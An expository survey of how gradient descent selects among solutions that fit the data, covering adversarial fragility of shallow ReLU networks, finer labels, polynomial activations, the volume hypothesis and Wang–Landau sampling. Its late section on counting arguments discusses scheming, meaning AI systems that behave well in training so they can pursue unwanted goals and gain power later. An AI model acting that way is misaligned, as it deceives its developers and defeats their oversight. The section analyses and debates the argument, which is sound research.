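A KKT point of the maximum-margin problem may not be the solution with the smallest weights. Vardi and colleagues note that it may not even be a local optimum.

A small case shows how training can end at a local optimum that is not global. The training set has two examples with positive labels, which are unit vectors 100° apart. The network is a sum of two ReLU neurons without bias terms. A single neuron pointing halfway between the examples can give both a margin of 1 with ½‖θ‖² of about 1.56, while the other neuron stays at zero. Alternatively, each neuron can point at a different example, in which case each contributes 1 to ½‖θ‖², for a total of 2.

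If each neuron starts out active on a different example, with a positive output weight, gradient flow converges to the arrangement with the higher value of the constrained objective. Each neuron receives a gradient only from its own example, and moving towards that example turns it further away from the other because the angle between the examples is greater than 90°. No small change in the weights lowers the objective without breaking a constraint. The training loss still tends to zero, as it would in the other arrangement.

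### Weight length and distance to the boundary

A larger margin makes a linear classifier more robust, because the distance from an example to the decision boundary is its margin divided by the length of the weight vector, as in the cow example. We might expect a larger margin to make a network more robust too.

In a network with a hidden layer, the distance depends on how quickly the output changes as the input moves, and the length of the weight vector is a poor measure of this rate. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with two small networks. The following example adapts them and adds a third, which *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature-averaging network.

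Let the inputs have d = 10,000 dimensions. The data are k = 100 mutually perpendicular points, μ₁ to μ₁₀₀, which we can think of as cluster centres. Each has length √d = 100, and half have positive labels. In the first network, each point has its own neuron, which computes ReLU(2μⱼ·x/d − 1). The neuron outputs 1 at its own point. At every other point its input is −1, well below the threshold for switching on. The second network also has one neuron per point, but each computes ReLU(μⱼ·x/d), with no threshold. The third has only two neurons. One responds to the sum of the positive points divided by d, and the other to the sum of the negative points divided by d. In all three networks, the neurons for positive points add to the output and those for negative points subtract from it.

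All three networks output exactly +1 or −1, as required, at all 100 points. The table gives each network's objective value in the maximum-margin problem, after balancing the weights of the two layers to minimize it. It also gives the length of the smallest change that moves one of the points to the wrong side of the boundary.

| Network | Cost ½‖θ‖² | Smallest change that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|
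| 100 neurons with a threshold | 100 | 71 |
| 100 neurons without a threshold | 1 | 14 |
| 2 averaging neurons | 0.14 | 10 |

We can fool the averaging network at a positive point by subtracting one hundredth of each positive point from the input and adding one hundredth of each negative point. The positive neuron's output falls from 1 to 0.5, because each of the 50 positive points lowers it by 0.01. The negative neuron's output likewise rises from 0 to 0.5, so the two cancel, and moving any further in this direction flips the answer. The change is the sum of 100 perpendicular pieces of length 1, so its length is √100 = 10. In general the length is √(d/k), so the network becomes more fragile as the number of clusters k grows.

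Small changes like these have no such effect on the network with thresholds, because its other neurons stay switched off until the input has moved a long way towards their points. The shortest path to the wrong answer passes through the midpoint between the input's own point and a point with the opposite label, at a distance of 100/√2, or about 71. A change of length 50 can bring the output to zero, but not to the wrong sign. This network is seven times as robust as the averaging one, but the quantity minimised in the problem that describes where training ends is about 700 times as large for it.

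### Fragility at every training point

The example compares networks built by hand. Vardi and colleagues proved that training itself leads to fragile ones for a whole class of datasets. They consider m training points of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with at least a fixed share c of the points in each class. If p is the largest inner product between two different points, ignoring its sign, the theorem requires

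m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

When the points are exactly perpendicular, p is zero and the dataset can contain about d/3 points, where d is the number of dimensions. For random points, p is much larger, and the dataset can contain only about √d points.

A robust network exists for such data. It has one neuron per training point, with a threshold high enough that only its own point switches it on. If no inner product is larger than d/2, a change of length up to √d/8 cannot flip this network's answer at any training point. Vardi and colleagues proved that every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem can be made to give the wrong answer at every training point by a change of length at most a constant times √(d/m)/c. If m grows in proportion to d, as perpendicular points allow, this length stays bounded while the robust network's √d/8 grows.

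The proof relies on the KKT formula for θ, which makes each neuron's incoming weights in a two-layer network a weighted sum of training points. In neurons that add to the output, positive points have a plus sign and negative points have a minus sign. In neurons that subtract from the output, the signs are reversed. Subtracting the sum of all the negative points from the sum of all the positive points gives a direction, and moving a positive example against it lowers the input to every adding neuron and raises the input to every subtracting neuron. Because the points are nearly perpendicular, their contributions add up instead of cancelling. Some subtracting neurons may be switched off at first, so the initial part of the move only brings them to their threshold. A further short move takes the output from 1 to −1 or lower.

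This argument holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, provided that training fits the data. It also covers every KKT point, including the one with the best margin, so escaping a poor local optimum of the maximum-margin problem would not make the network robust. The same perturbation, up to sign, fools the network at every training point, and it also fools any other two-layer network that training might have produced from the same data. In practice, too, researchers have found that a single perturbation can fool a network on many images and often transfers to other networks.

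The condition on m is restrictive. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so even if the images were all perpendicular to one another, the theorem would cover at most 1,024 of the 50,000 training examples. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger datasets of random points, with up to 1,000 dimensions and more than 30,000 examples. Moving the examples in the predicted direction still flipped the classification of all those with margins within 10% of the smallest, which made up at least 92% of the data. The changes were much shorter than √d, and varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made little difference. However, the labels were random, so the networks had nothing general to learn. The theorem also covers only the training points, while robustness usually matters on new inputs.

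### Accurate on new inputs and still fragile

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs by replacing individual training points with clusters. Their data have k nearly perpendicular cluster centres of length √d. Each example is a centre plus random noise, and all examples in a cluster share a label. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include some from every cluster with high probability.

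For this kind of data, they proved that the network at every KKT point of the maximum-margin problem classifies almost all new examples correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. But they also proved that an input change of length at most a constant times √(d/k) makes it misclassify almost all of them, as long as both classes keep a fixed share of the clusters. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster is also accurate on almost all new examples, and it withstands input changes of length up to √d/8.

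Even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, can be more robust than the trained network on this data. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, this classifier is as accurate as the network, but fooling it takes a change to the input on the order of √d. They liken the trained network to a linear classifier, which reacts to movement in all k cluster directions at once.

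Of the three causes of a disappointing solution, the main one here is selection. Both the robust network and the fragile one can bring the training loss as close to zero as we like if their weights are allowed to grow. But the objective also contributes. If we fix the length of the weight vector, the averaging network in the table has much larger outputs than the thresholded one and so a lower loss. Adding a penalty on weight length would make the objective explicitly favor the averaging network.

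Such a penalty can also help robustness when the data lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the input space, according to a result by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi summarised in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023). The gradient of a first-layer neuron is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes its weights in directions perpendicular to the data. The random starting values in those directions remain, and an adversary can exploit them. Starting with smaller weights or penalising their length shrinks these values, which makes the network more robust to changes perpendicular to the data.

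The theorem by Frei and colleagues has demanding conditions. With perpendicular centres, 10,000 dimensions and noise of only 0.01 in each dimension, it covers at most 26 clusters, and with noise of 1 it covers none. The effect may still occur when these conditions aren't met. But real photographs don't form a modest number of round clusters with perpendicular centres, so the theorem is better evidence about what gradient descent can do than about why a particular image classifier fails.

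### How training arrives at averages

The proofs based on KKT points describe the limit of endless training, which no real run reaches. Li and colleagues instead follow ordinary gradient descent through a finite number of steps. Their data again come from k clusters, this time with exactly perpendicular centres and noise of 1 in each dimension. They train only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network, starting from very small weights.

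After a number of steps on the order of 1/η, where η is the learning rate, every neuron that adds to the output has weights close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres. Every neuron that subtracts has weights close to the same multiple of the sum of the negative centres. The result is in effect the two-neuron network from the table. It classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but its robust accuracy is close to zero for changes on the order of √(d/k). This proves, under slightly different conditions, part of a conjecture by Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*

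The averaging happens because all clusters in a class share the same label. Examples from each positive cluster pull an adding neuron towards their own centre with about the same strength, so together they pull it towards the average of the centres. One average per class is enough to classify the training examples, so minimising the loss does little to make the neurons specialise.

This proof requires the number of dimensions to be at least on the order of k¹⁰, or about 10²⁰ for 100 clusters. The table with 10,000 dimensions therefore illustrates only the geometry. Li and colleagues still found the averaging pattern in a simulation with 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁰ dimensions the proof would require.

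### Labels for individual features

If the network averages because the labels are too coarse, finer labels may prevent it, and Li and colleagues proved that they do in this setting. They trained a network to identify which of the k clusters each example came from, without using information about how the clusters were grouped into classes. To classify an example as positive or negative, they added the probabilities the network assigned to the positive clusters and subtracted those it assigned to the negative ones.

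With these labels, gradient descent makes each neuron point towards a single cluster centre. The combined classifier withstands changes on the order of √d. This is the best possible up to a constant factor, because the clusters are only about that far apart. The softmax function that produces these probabilities suppresses small responses from other clusters, as the thresholds do in the hand-built network.

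Fragile solutions still exist under finer labels. Li and colleagues constructed another network in which each neuron responds to its own cluster centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network also identifies the clusters almost perfectly and has a training loss near zero, but a change on the order of √(d/k) can make it misclassify an input. Gradient descent avoids this solution because of its implicit bias. The same training method therefore selects a fragile network under coarse labels and a robust one under fine labels.

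Li and colleagues also tested the idea on images. They grouped the MNIST digits into odd and even, and split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. For each dataset, they trained one deep residual network with the two group labels and another with the original ten labels. They compared both networks on the two-group task, under attacks that repeatedly adjust an image in the direction that most increases the loss. The networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets.

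In another experiment, they trained only the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network and compared the weights with the average internal representation of each class. When the ten classes were grouped into two labels, the weights for each label were about equally aligned with all five of its classes. With ten labels, the weights for each label were aligned mainly with its own class. This matches the theory, but the network that produced the representations had already been trained on CIFAR-10, which may have made the classes easier to separate than they are in the raw images.

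The improvement on images might also have other causes, since ten labels give a network more information about each picture. Ordinary class labels are too coarse to solve the problem, because networks trained to recognise many classes are still easy to fool. Li and colleagues suspect that such networks combine many robust local features of an object into one fragile feature. They cite earlier studies in which labels for object parts substantially improved the robustness of recognition systems.

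### Activation functions that reverse the outcome

Min and Vidal changed the network and left the labels alone. They replaced the ordinary ReLU output of a neuron with weights w by

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

which they call a polynomial ReLU. With p = 1 it is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a higher p multiplies the ordinary output by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between x and w, so a neuron responds much less to inputs that it does not point towards. For example, an averaging neuron for 50 perpendicular centres is at an angle of about 82° to each of them. With p = 3, this reduces its response at every centre to 2% of the ordinary value, whereas a neuron that points straight at one centre keeps its full response there.

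The maximum-margin problem still applies because the new network is also homogeneous, but this change reverses which arrangement has the smaller weight penalty. Suppose the 100 centres of the earlier example have length 1. With ordinary ReLU neurons, the penalty is about 14 for two averaging neurons and 100 for one neuron per centre without thresholds. With p = 2, it is 100 for both arrangements. With p = 3, it is about 707 for averaging and still 100 for one neuron per centre, so a preference for small weights favours separate neurons.

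Separate neurons of this kind are also much more robust than the unthresholded ReLU neurons in the table. An adversary gains little by spreading a change over many centres, because each small response is raised to a power. For example, the squares of a hundred shifts of 0.01 add up to only 0.01, although the shifts themselves add up to 1. Min and Vidal calculate that the answer flips at a distance of about √2/2 for centres of length 1, compared with 1/√k for the averaging ReLU network. At the scale of the earlier example, these distances are 71 and 10.

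In 2024 they proved robustness only for networks built by hand, and conjectured that training from small starting weights would find such networks when p is at least 3 but not too large. If p is very large, neurons respond to almost nothing and their gradients vanish. In experiments on real datasets, their shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) later proved that gradient flow finds an optimally robust classifier with this activation, without training on adversarial examples. The proof applies to two-layer networks and round clusters with perpendicular centres.

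Gradient descent does not always favour fragile networks. The outcome depends on the activation function, the labels and the arrangement of the data. All of these proofs concern shallow networks on artificial data. The choice of optimiser may also matter, since methods such as Adam can have a different implicit bias from gradient descent.

### Slow progress towards a robust limit

Even when the limit of training is robust, a run may take a very long time to get close to it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied this in a network with only two neurons and two training examples. The inputs are single numbers, with x = 1 labelled positive and x = −1 labelled negative. The network computes

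f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

The most robust decision boundary is at x = 0, at a distance of 1 from both examples. Once the average exponential loss is below 0.5, gradient flow always converges to a direction with this boundary. Smorodinsky and colleagues showed that gradient descent with ordinary steps has the same limit, but that for almost all starting weights the boundary's distance from x = 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

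The logarithm comes from the exponential loss. Late in training, each neuron is active on only one of the examples. Let u = w₁ + b₁ be the first neuron's output at x = 1. Each step increases u by ηe^(−u), so e^u grows by about η per step and u itself grows only like ln t. The second neuron behaves the same way. The boundary lies at

x = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

and as training continues, the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. Only the growth of the denominator moves the boundary towards zero, and it grows like ln t.

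Suppose the numerator settles at 1 and the denominator is exactly ln t. The boundary reaches 0.1 when ln t = 10, after about 22,000 steps. To reach 0.05, ln t must double to 20, which takes about 485 million steps. Reaching 0.01 would take more than 10⁴³ steps. Because the weights grow so slowly, Vardi and colleagues raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps in their experiments to get close enough to the limit.

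Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with a standard random initialisation in which the bias terms start at zero. In 2,368 of them, the network learned to classify both examples correctly. These networks all started with the boundary in exactly the right place, but unequal starting weights generally pushed it away early in training, and it then returned slowly. In about 10% of the successful runs, the numerator settled at 1 or more, as in the calculation above.

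Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same dynamics can arise in part of such a network, but they did not prove this. How much the delay matters also depends on how close to the best boundary the network needs to be. A boundary at 0.1 gives a robust radius of 0.9, and the maximum is 1. In the calculation above, the network therefore reaches 90% of the best possible robustness after 22,000 steps, and the enormous step counts are needed only for the last few per cent.

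## Sampling experiments: how common poor solutions are among those that fit the data

Proofs about fragile solutions cover shallow networks on artificial data. For other networks, nobody can yet derive which interpolating solution gradient-based training will reach. Researchers can still build poor solutions deliberately and estimate how much of the weight space such solutions fill.

### Poor solutions built on purpose

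Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, looked for weights that fit the training data but fail on new inputs. They took a second set of examples from the same source and trained the network to get those wrong. Their "poisoned" loss was

(1 − β) × (average of −ln p over the training set) + β × (average of −ln(1 − p) over the second set)

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and β is the share of each mini-batch that comes from the second set. The first part falls as the network gets the training examples right, and the second falls as it gets the other examples wrong. A network with enough weights can bring both close to zero. Its weights are then also close to a global minimum of the ordinary training loss, which is the first part alone.

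They trained a network normally on a swiss roll dataset, which has two classes of points arranged in a spiral, and started a poisoned search from the weights at every tenth epoch (one pass through the training data). The searches found solutions close to every starting point, all with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The normal run ended at 98.5% test accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a deep residual network reached 97.1% test accuracy after normal training and 28.2% after poisoned training. Both versions classified every training image correctly.

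Huang and colleagues needed extra labelled examples to steer the network towards these solutions. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, reached them with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the correct labels, by changing only the starting weights. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels.

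On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network that started this way fitted all the training images but classified only 56.0% of test images correctly, compared with 84.8% from an ordinary random start. Its weights moved by about 21% of the length of the final weight vector from the corrupted start, and by about 95% from a random start. This suggests that the corrupted start led to lower test accuracy because gradient descent changed the memorising network just enough to fit the correct labels.

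Common additions to training overcame the effect of the corrupted start. Liu and colleagues tested random crops and flips of the images, a penalty on the length of the weight vector, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With all three, the network reached 95.3% from either start. With momentum alone, it reached 89.0% from the corrupted start and 89.2% from a random one. Standard training can therefore reach poor solutions, but only from an unusual start and with a basic method.

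### The volume hypothesis

Huang and colleagues offered an explanation for why ordinary training misses poor solutions, even if they lie close to its path. They trained a network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that do not follow the gradient. All 13 produced networks that did far better on new images than a linear model that fit the training data perfectly, so the researchers attributed most of the effect to the shape of the loss landscape. They argued that good solutions sit in wider basins, and that in a space with many dimensions a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume.

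They defined a basin as the region around a solution where the loss stays below 0.1. If r is the distance from the solution to the edge of the basin in a random direction, and n is the number of weights, the volume is

V = ωₙ × (average of rⁿ over all directions)

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. One of their networks had 269,722 weights. For a network of that size, a basin that is 10% wider in every direction has about 10^11,000 times the volume. Their estimates for SVHN differed by a similar amount: the basins of good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones.

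These volume estimates are rough because raising r to such a high power makes the average depend almost entirely on the widest directions, most of which a sample of 3,000 will miss. Other researchers use flatness at the solution as a proxy for volume that takes less computation. Either way, a basin's volume gives the chance of hitting it with a random guess, but gradient descent does not pick solutions at random.

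In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) generalised this idea into the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of the space than those that do not. If so, the network's design would explain most of its success on new inputs, and the implicit bias of gradient descent would matter little.

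Chiang and colleagues tested the claim with a method they called guess and check. They drew all the weights at random, kept the network if it classified every training example correctly, and otherwise drew again. The networks they kept are a fair sample of the solutions that fit the training data perfectly. The researchers reported that these networks did about as well on test images as networks trained with gradient descent.

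Guess and check is only practical for tiny training sets. A function that labelled inputs at random would fit n examples from two classes with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in 65,000 for 16 examples and one in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, fitting 30 examples would take about 10³⁰ guesses. Random networks don't label inputs completely at random, so their chances differ, but the number of guesses needed still rises steeply with the number of examples.

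### A rebuttal from small training sets

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and attributed its result to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for gradient descent. With each method, they produced 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. When they used a standard initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, accuracy rose to 96.3% for gradient descent. It stayed the same for guess and check, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change their classifications.

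Large starting weights hurt gradient descent because they make the outputs large. Suppose the network classifies an example correctly with a margin of 20. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the output then has a size of about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, so training almost stops once every answer is right, even if the decision boundary runs close to the examples. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random networks with networks whose training had ended early.

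Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check. These already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved the test accuracy of nearly all of them. So the solutions that gradient descent reaches are better than the typical one, and they must fill only a small part of the space of interpolating solutions. Making the networks wider improved the test accuracy of those trained by gradient descent but not of those sampled at random. Making them deeper lowered the accuracy of random networks and lowered or did not change that of trained ones.

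Gradient descent did not find the best available solution either. The narrowest network generalised much better when trained on 400 images than when trained on a small subset of them. The weights it learned from all 400 also fit any such subset, so a better solution existed for the subset than the one gradient descent found.

The experiments comparing guess-and-check with gradient descent all used two classes and at most 32 training images, so they don't show whether gradient descent keeps its advantage when the data rule out more of the poor solutions.

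### Density estimates that support the hypothesis

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used a method from physics for measuring volumes too small to find by guessing. It applied the method to a small network that separates two-dimensional points arranged in spirals. Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test result. Typical weights that fit the training data had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. Peleg and Hein found the opposite in their random networks, so the effect of depth seems to depend on the task and the design.

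Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the method to larger problems. They treated the weights as the positions of particles and the loss as energy, then explored the loss landscape with algorithms from molecular simulation. The journal version (2026) covers four tasks and reports that the solutions filling the most volume generally did better on test data than those found by standard training. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one case it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

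This is a stronger claim than the volume hypothesis requires. If it holds in general, gradient descent finds solutions slightly worse than a random draw from those that fit the data. Peleg and Hein had found gradient descent clearly better than a random draw.

### Wang–Landau sampling step by step

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the two groups disagreed because they had used different amounts of data. To test this, they studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so that volume can be measured by counting weight settings. g(A, Q) is the number of settings with which the network classifies A training images and Q test images correctly. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, giving 2^75,958 settings, far too many to check one by one.

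Wang–Landau sampling estimates g with a random walk. If we already knew g, we could make the walk visit every combination of A and Q equally often by making it reluctant to enter common combinations. The method learns g by adjusting this reluctance until the visits even out:

1. Set the estimate of ln g to zero for every combination, and set the visit counts to zero. Choose an increment, starting at 1.
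2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine in these experiments) and compute the new A and Q.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), using the current estimates, or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise undo it.
4. Add the increment to ln g for the combination where the walk now stands, and add 1 to its visit count.
5. When the least visited combination has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, reset the counts, halve the increment and carry on. Stop when the increment is tiny.

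Suppose there are only two combinations, one with a million settings and good test accuracy, and the other with a thousand settings and poor accuracy. At first the walk spends nearly all its time in the larger combination. Each step there raises the estimate for that combination, which makes the walk less likely to return after leaving. The walk visits the two equally often once their estimates of ln g differ by about 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000. We then know that good settings outnumber poor ones by a thousand to one, although the walk has visited only a small fraction of the settings.

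Pakman and colleagues limited the walk to settings with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a band ten percentage points wide. They split that band among several walks that occasionally exchanged positions, but the longest calculation still took 645 hours.

### Random and trained networks at 30, 300 and 600 images

For settings with no training errors, the count g peaks sharply at one test accuracy, so a randomly drawn interpolating solution would almost certainly score close to that value. The table compares this accuracy with the average test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set at each step, both in per cent. Fashion-MNIST has ten classes, like MNIST, but contains pictures of clothing.

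| Data and network | 30 images: random | 30 images: trained | 300 images: random | 300 images: trained | 600 images: random | 600 images: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
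| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 79.6 |

With 30 training images, the trained networks lead by 21 to 30 percentage points, and with 600 they lead by 5 to 14. The peak also narrows as the training set grows, meaning the interpolating solutions become more similar in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of good solutions becomes the more important factor as data accumulate.

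The numbers support this only in part. Most of the narrowing happens between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, gradient descent's lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper MNIST network, and with mini-batches it grew for three of the six networks. On MNIST, the gap also widens if we compare the ratio of errors instead of the difference in accuracy. The base network's random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as its trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two MNIST networks, but it fell for all three networks on Fashion-MNIST.

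In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the random solutions never overtook the trained ones, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported that they did on their tasks. Pakman and colleagues suggest that larger training sets explain Yang and colleagues' result, but their own experiments stop at 600 images, so they do not show whether random solutions would catch up with more data. Networks with two-valued weights also need a modified form of gradient descent, whose bias could differ from that of standard gradient descent.

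### Accuracy on ordinary inputs is not robustness

The sampling studies by Chiang, Peleg and Hein, Yang, and Pakman and their co-workers measured performance on ordinary test inputs, not robustness. A density of test accuracies can't show what share of solutions are robust, because robust and fragile solutions can score equally well. In the earlier example with 100 perpendicular cluster centres, the averaging network and the network with thresholds both classify every centre correctly, so g(A, Q) would count them together, even though one is seven times as robust as the other.

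Liu and colleagues tested the robustness of their 50-layer networks by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The networks that started from random labels and continued with plain gradient descent were easier to fool than those from an ordinary start, and networks trained with all three additions were harder to fool. In this case, the solutions with poor test accuracy were also the fragile ones. The attack takes a single step, so it can miss weaknesses that a stronger attack would find.

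*The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison of two solutions with the same perfect test score. Both were small transformers that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 67. One was produced by standard training with the AdamW optimiser and the other by Wang–Landau sampling, which favours solutions that fill a large volume. Their weight vectors had the same length. Zhang and colleagues then trained both networks on the original data plus 500 randomly labelled examples until they had memorised those as well. Accuracy on the original test questions fell to about 75% for the AdamW network but only to about 95% for the sampled one. When the new examples instead followed a similar rule of arithmetic, the gap was smaller, with accuracy at about 97% for the AdamW network and almost 100% for the sampled one.

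This is robustness to further training, which may not imply robustness to changed inputs. The sampled network spread its computation over many more independent directions in its weight matrices, whereas other researchers had found that networks which withstand adversarial examples tend to use fewer. The experiment compares only one network of each kind, with repeats only of the second phase of training, and the sampled one began with a higher training loss (about 0.37 against 0.14). Still, it shows that two solutions with identical test scores can differ a lot in another property that developers care about.

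### The counting argument about goals

The question of how common poor solutions are also appears in a debate about advanced AI systems. Some researchers argue that a system which behaves well throughout its training will probably have goals that its developers did not want. Their reasoning needs three premises:

1. Many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training.
2. Only a small share of those goals are ones the developers want.
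3. Training does not favour the wanted goals strongly enough to make up for their small number.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the counting argument for scheming, in which a system behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a system could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour protects whatever goal it has from being trained away, whereas a system that values good behaviour for its own sake needs a much more specific goal. Carlsmith prefers a looser form of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless we have a reason to rule it out. This form does not assume that training picks goals in proportion to their number. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for systems that are capable of it and trained with standard methods.

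Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) reach a much more confident conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue more from the history of evolution than from an explicit count. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and use contraception. They think training could likewise leave a system with any of a wide range of preferences, very few of which would be good for people.

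The premise that many goals fit the same behaviour resembles underspecification, which researchers have observed in ordinary networks. The premise that few of these goals are wanted depends on what counts as a separate goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea that a trained network has a separate part that stores its goal and could hold one goal as easily as another. If goals are only a way of describing patterns of behaviour, there may be no definite set of them to count.

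### How training weights the solutions

Belrose and Pope object mainly to the weighting, pointing out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network must behave in a specific way to label new images correctly, whereas one that merely fits its training data can do anything on new images. There are far more ways to do the latter, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that fail on new images, but it usually doesn't.

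Ten thousand test images with ten classes can be labelled in 10^10,000 ways, and nearly all of those labellings get about 10% of the images right. If every labelling that agrees with the training data were equally likely, a randomly sampled network that fits the data would also score about 10%. In the table, such networks score around 30% with 30 training images and between 66% and 77% with 600. Gradient descent cannot explain their higher accuracy, because they came from random sampling. The design of the network gives some behaviours vastly more of the weight space than others, so it is wrong to count all behaviours as equally likely.

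That defeats the simplest form of the counting argument but not every form. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Belrose and Pope that it makes sense to count programs or settings of the weights, not behaviours. Such a count already implies that networks should generalise, because a simple behaviour corresponds to more programs or settings than a complex one does. It could still favour unwanted goals if those are simple too. Settling the dispute would then require measuring how much of the weight space leads to wanted goals and how much to unwanted ones, which nobody has done.

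The existing experiments could not have measured how common unwanted goals are among solutions that fit the data. A system with an unwanted goal that behaves well whenever it is tested gets the same perfect test score as a system with the goal its developers intended. The two differ only on inputs that the test leaves out, as in goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong aim. The networks in the table also had at most 151,862 weights and classified small images, so it makes little sense to attribute goals to them.

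Volume is also an imperfect guide to which solutions training finds. Gradient descent did better than random sampling throughout the table, and Liu and colleagues' experiments with corrupted starts show that the initial weights can override its usual bias. Post-training of a language model starts from pretrained weights, so the volume of solutions around a random start may be little help in predicting where it ends.

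### Shared circuits and selective breeding

Quintin Pope has proposed an explanation for why training should favour solutions that carry over to new cases. It concerns circuits, which are groups of weights that together perform one operation. If a circuit helps with a thousand training examples, each of them strengthens it, while only one example strengthens a circuit that memorises a single answer. General circuits should therefore grow faster, and a system trained on varied examples of good behaviour should acquire general habits of good behaviour.

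This helps explain why networks do more than memorise, though there are exceptions such as grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this with a liquid that cools too fast to form a crystal, and reports that gradient-based optimisers can trap networks in solutions that do not generalise. A bigger difficulty is that a circuit can be general but unwanted. In the cow example, the outline and the grass both help with every training picture, so each picture strengthens the network's reliance on both, and more so on the grass. Similarly, an ability to work out what the trainers will reward could help with every training example, whatever goal it serves.

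In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) responds to the comparison with evolution. He considers animal breeding a better analogy for training than natural selection, because a breeder chooses traits on purpose. He expects that people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would probably have both traits across the range of situations humans now face. He thinks the process might break down at abilities far beyond that range, and he calls the conclusion tentative.

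The comparison weakens the premise that training does not strongly favour wanted goals, since developers can keep adjusting what they select for. But a breeder can only select on behaviour they can observe. Two animals that act alike in every test are equally likely to be kept, even if they would act differently elsewhere, so the breeder's advantage depends on finding tests in which they behave differently.

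## Curvature measurements: whether flat minima are more robust

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead measure how the loss curves around a single solution. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly, usually measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A flat minimum has low sharpness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in *Flat Minima* (1997) that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016) revived the idea by comparing batch sizes, and found that small mini-batches led to flatter minima and lower test error than large ones.

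### Two reasons to expect flat minima to do better

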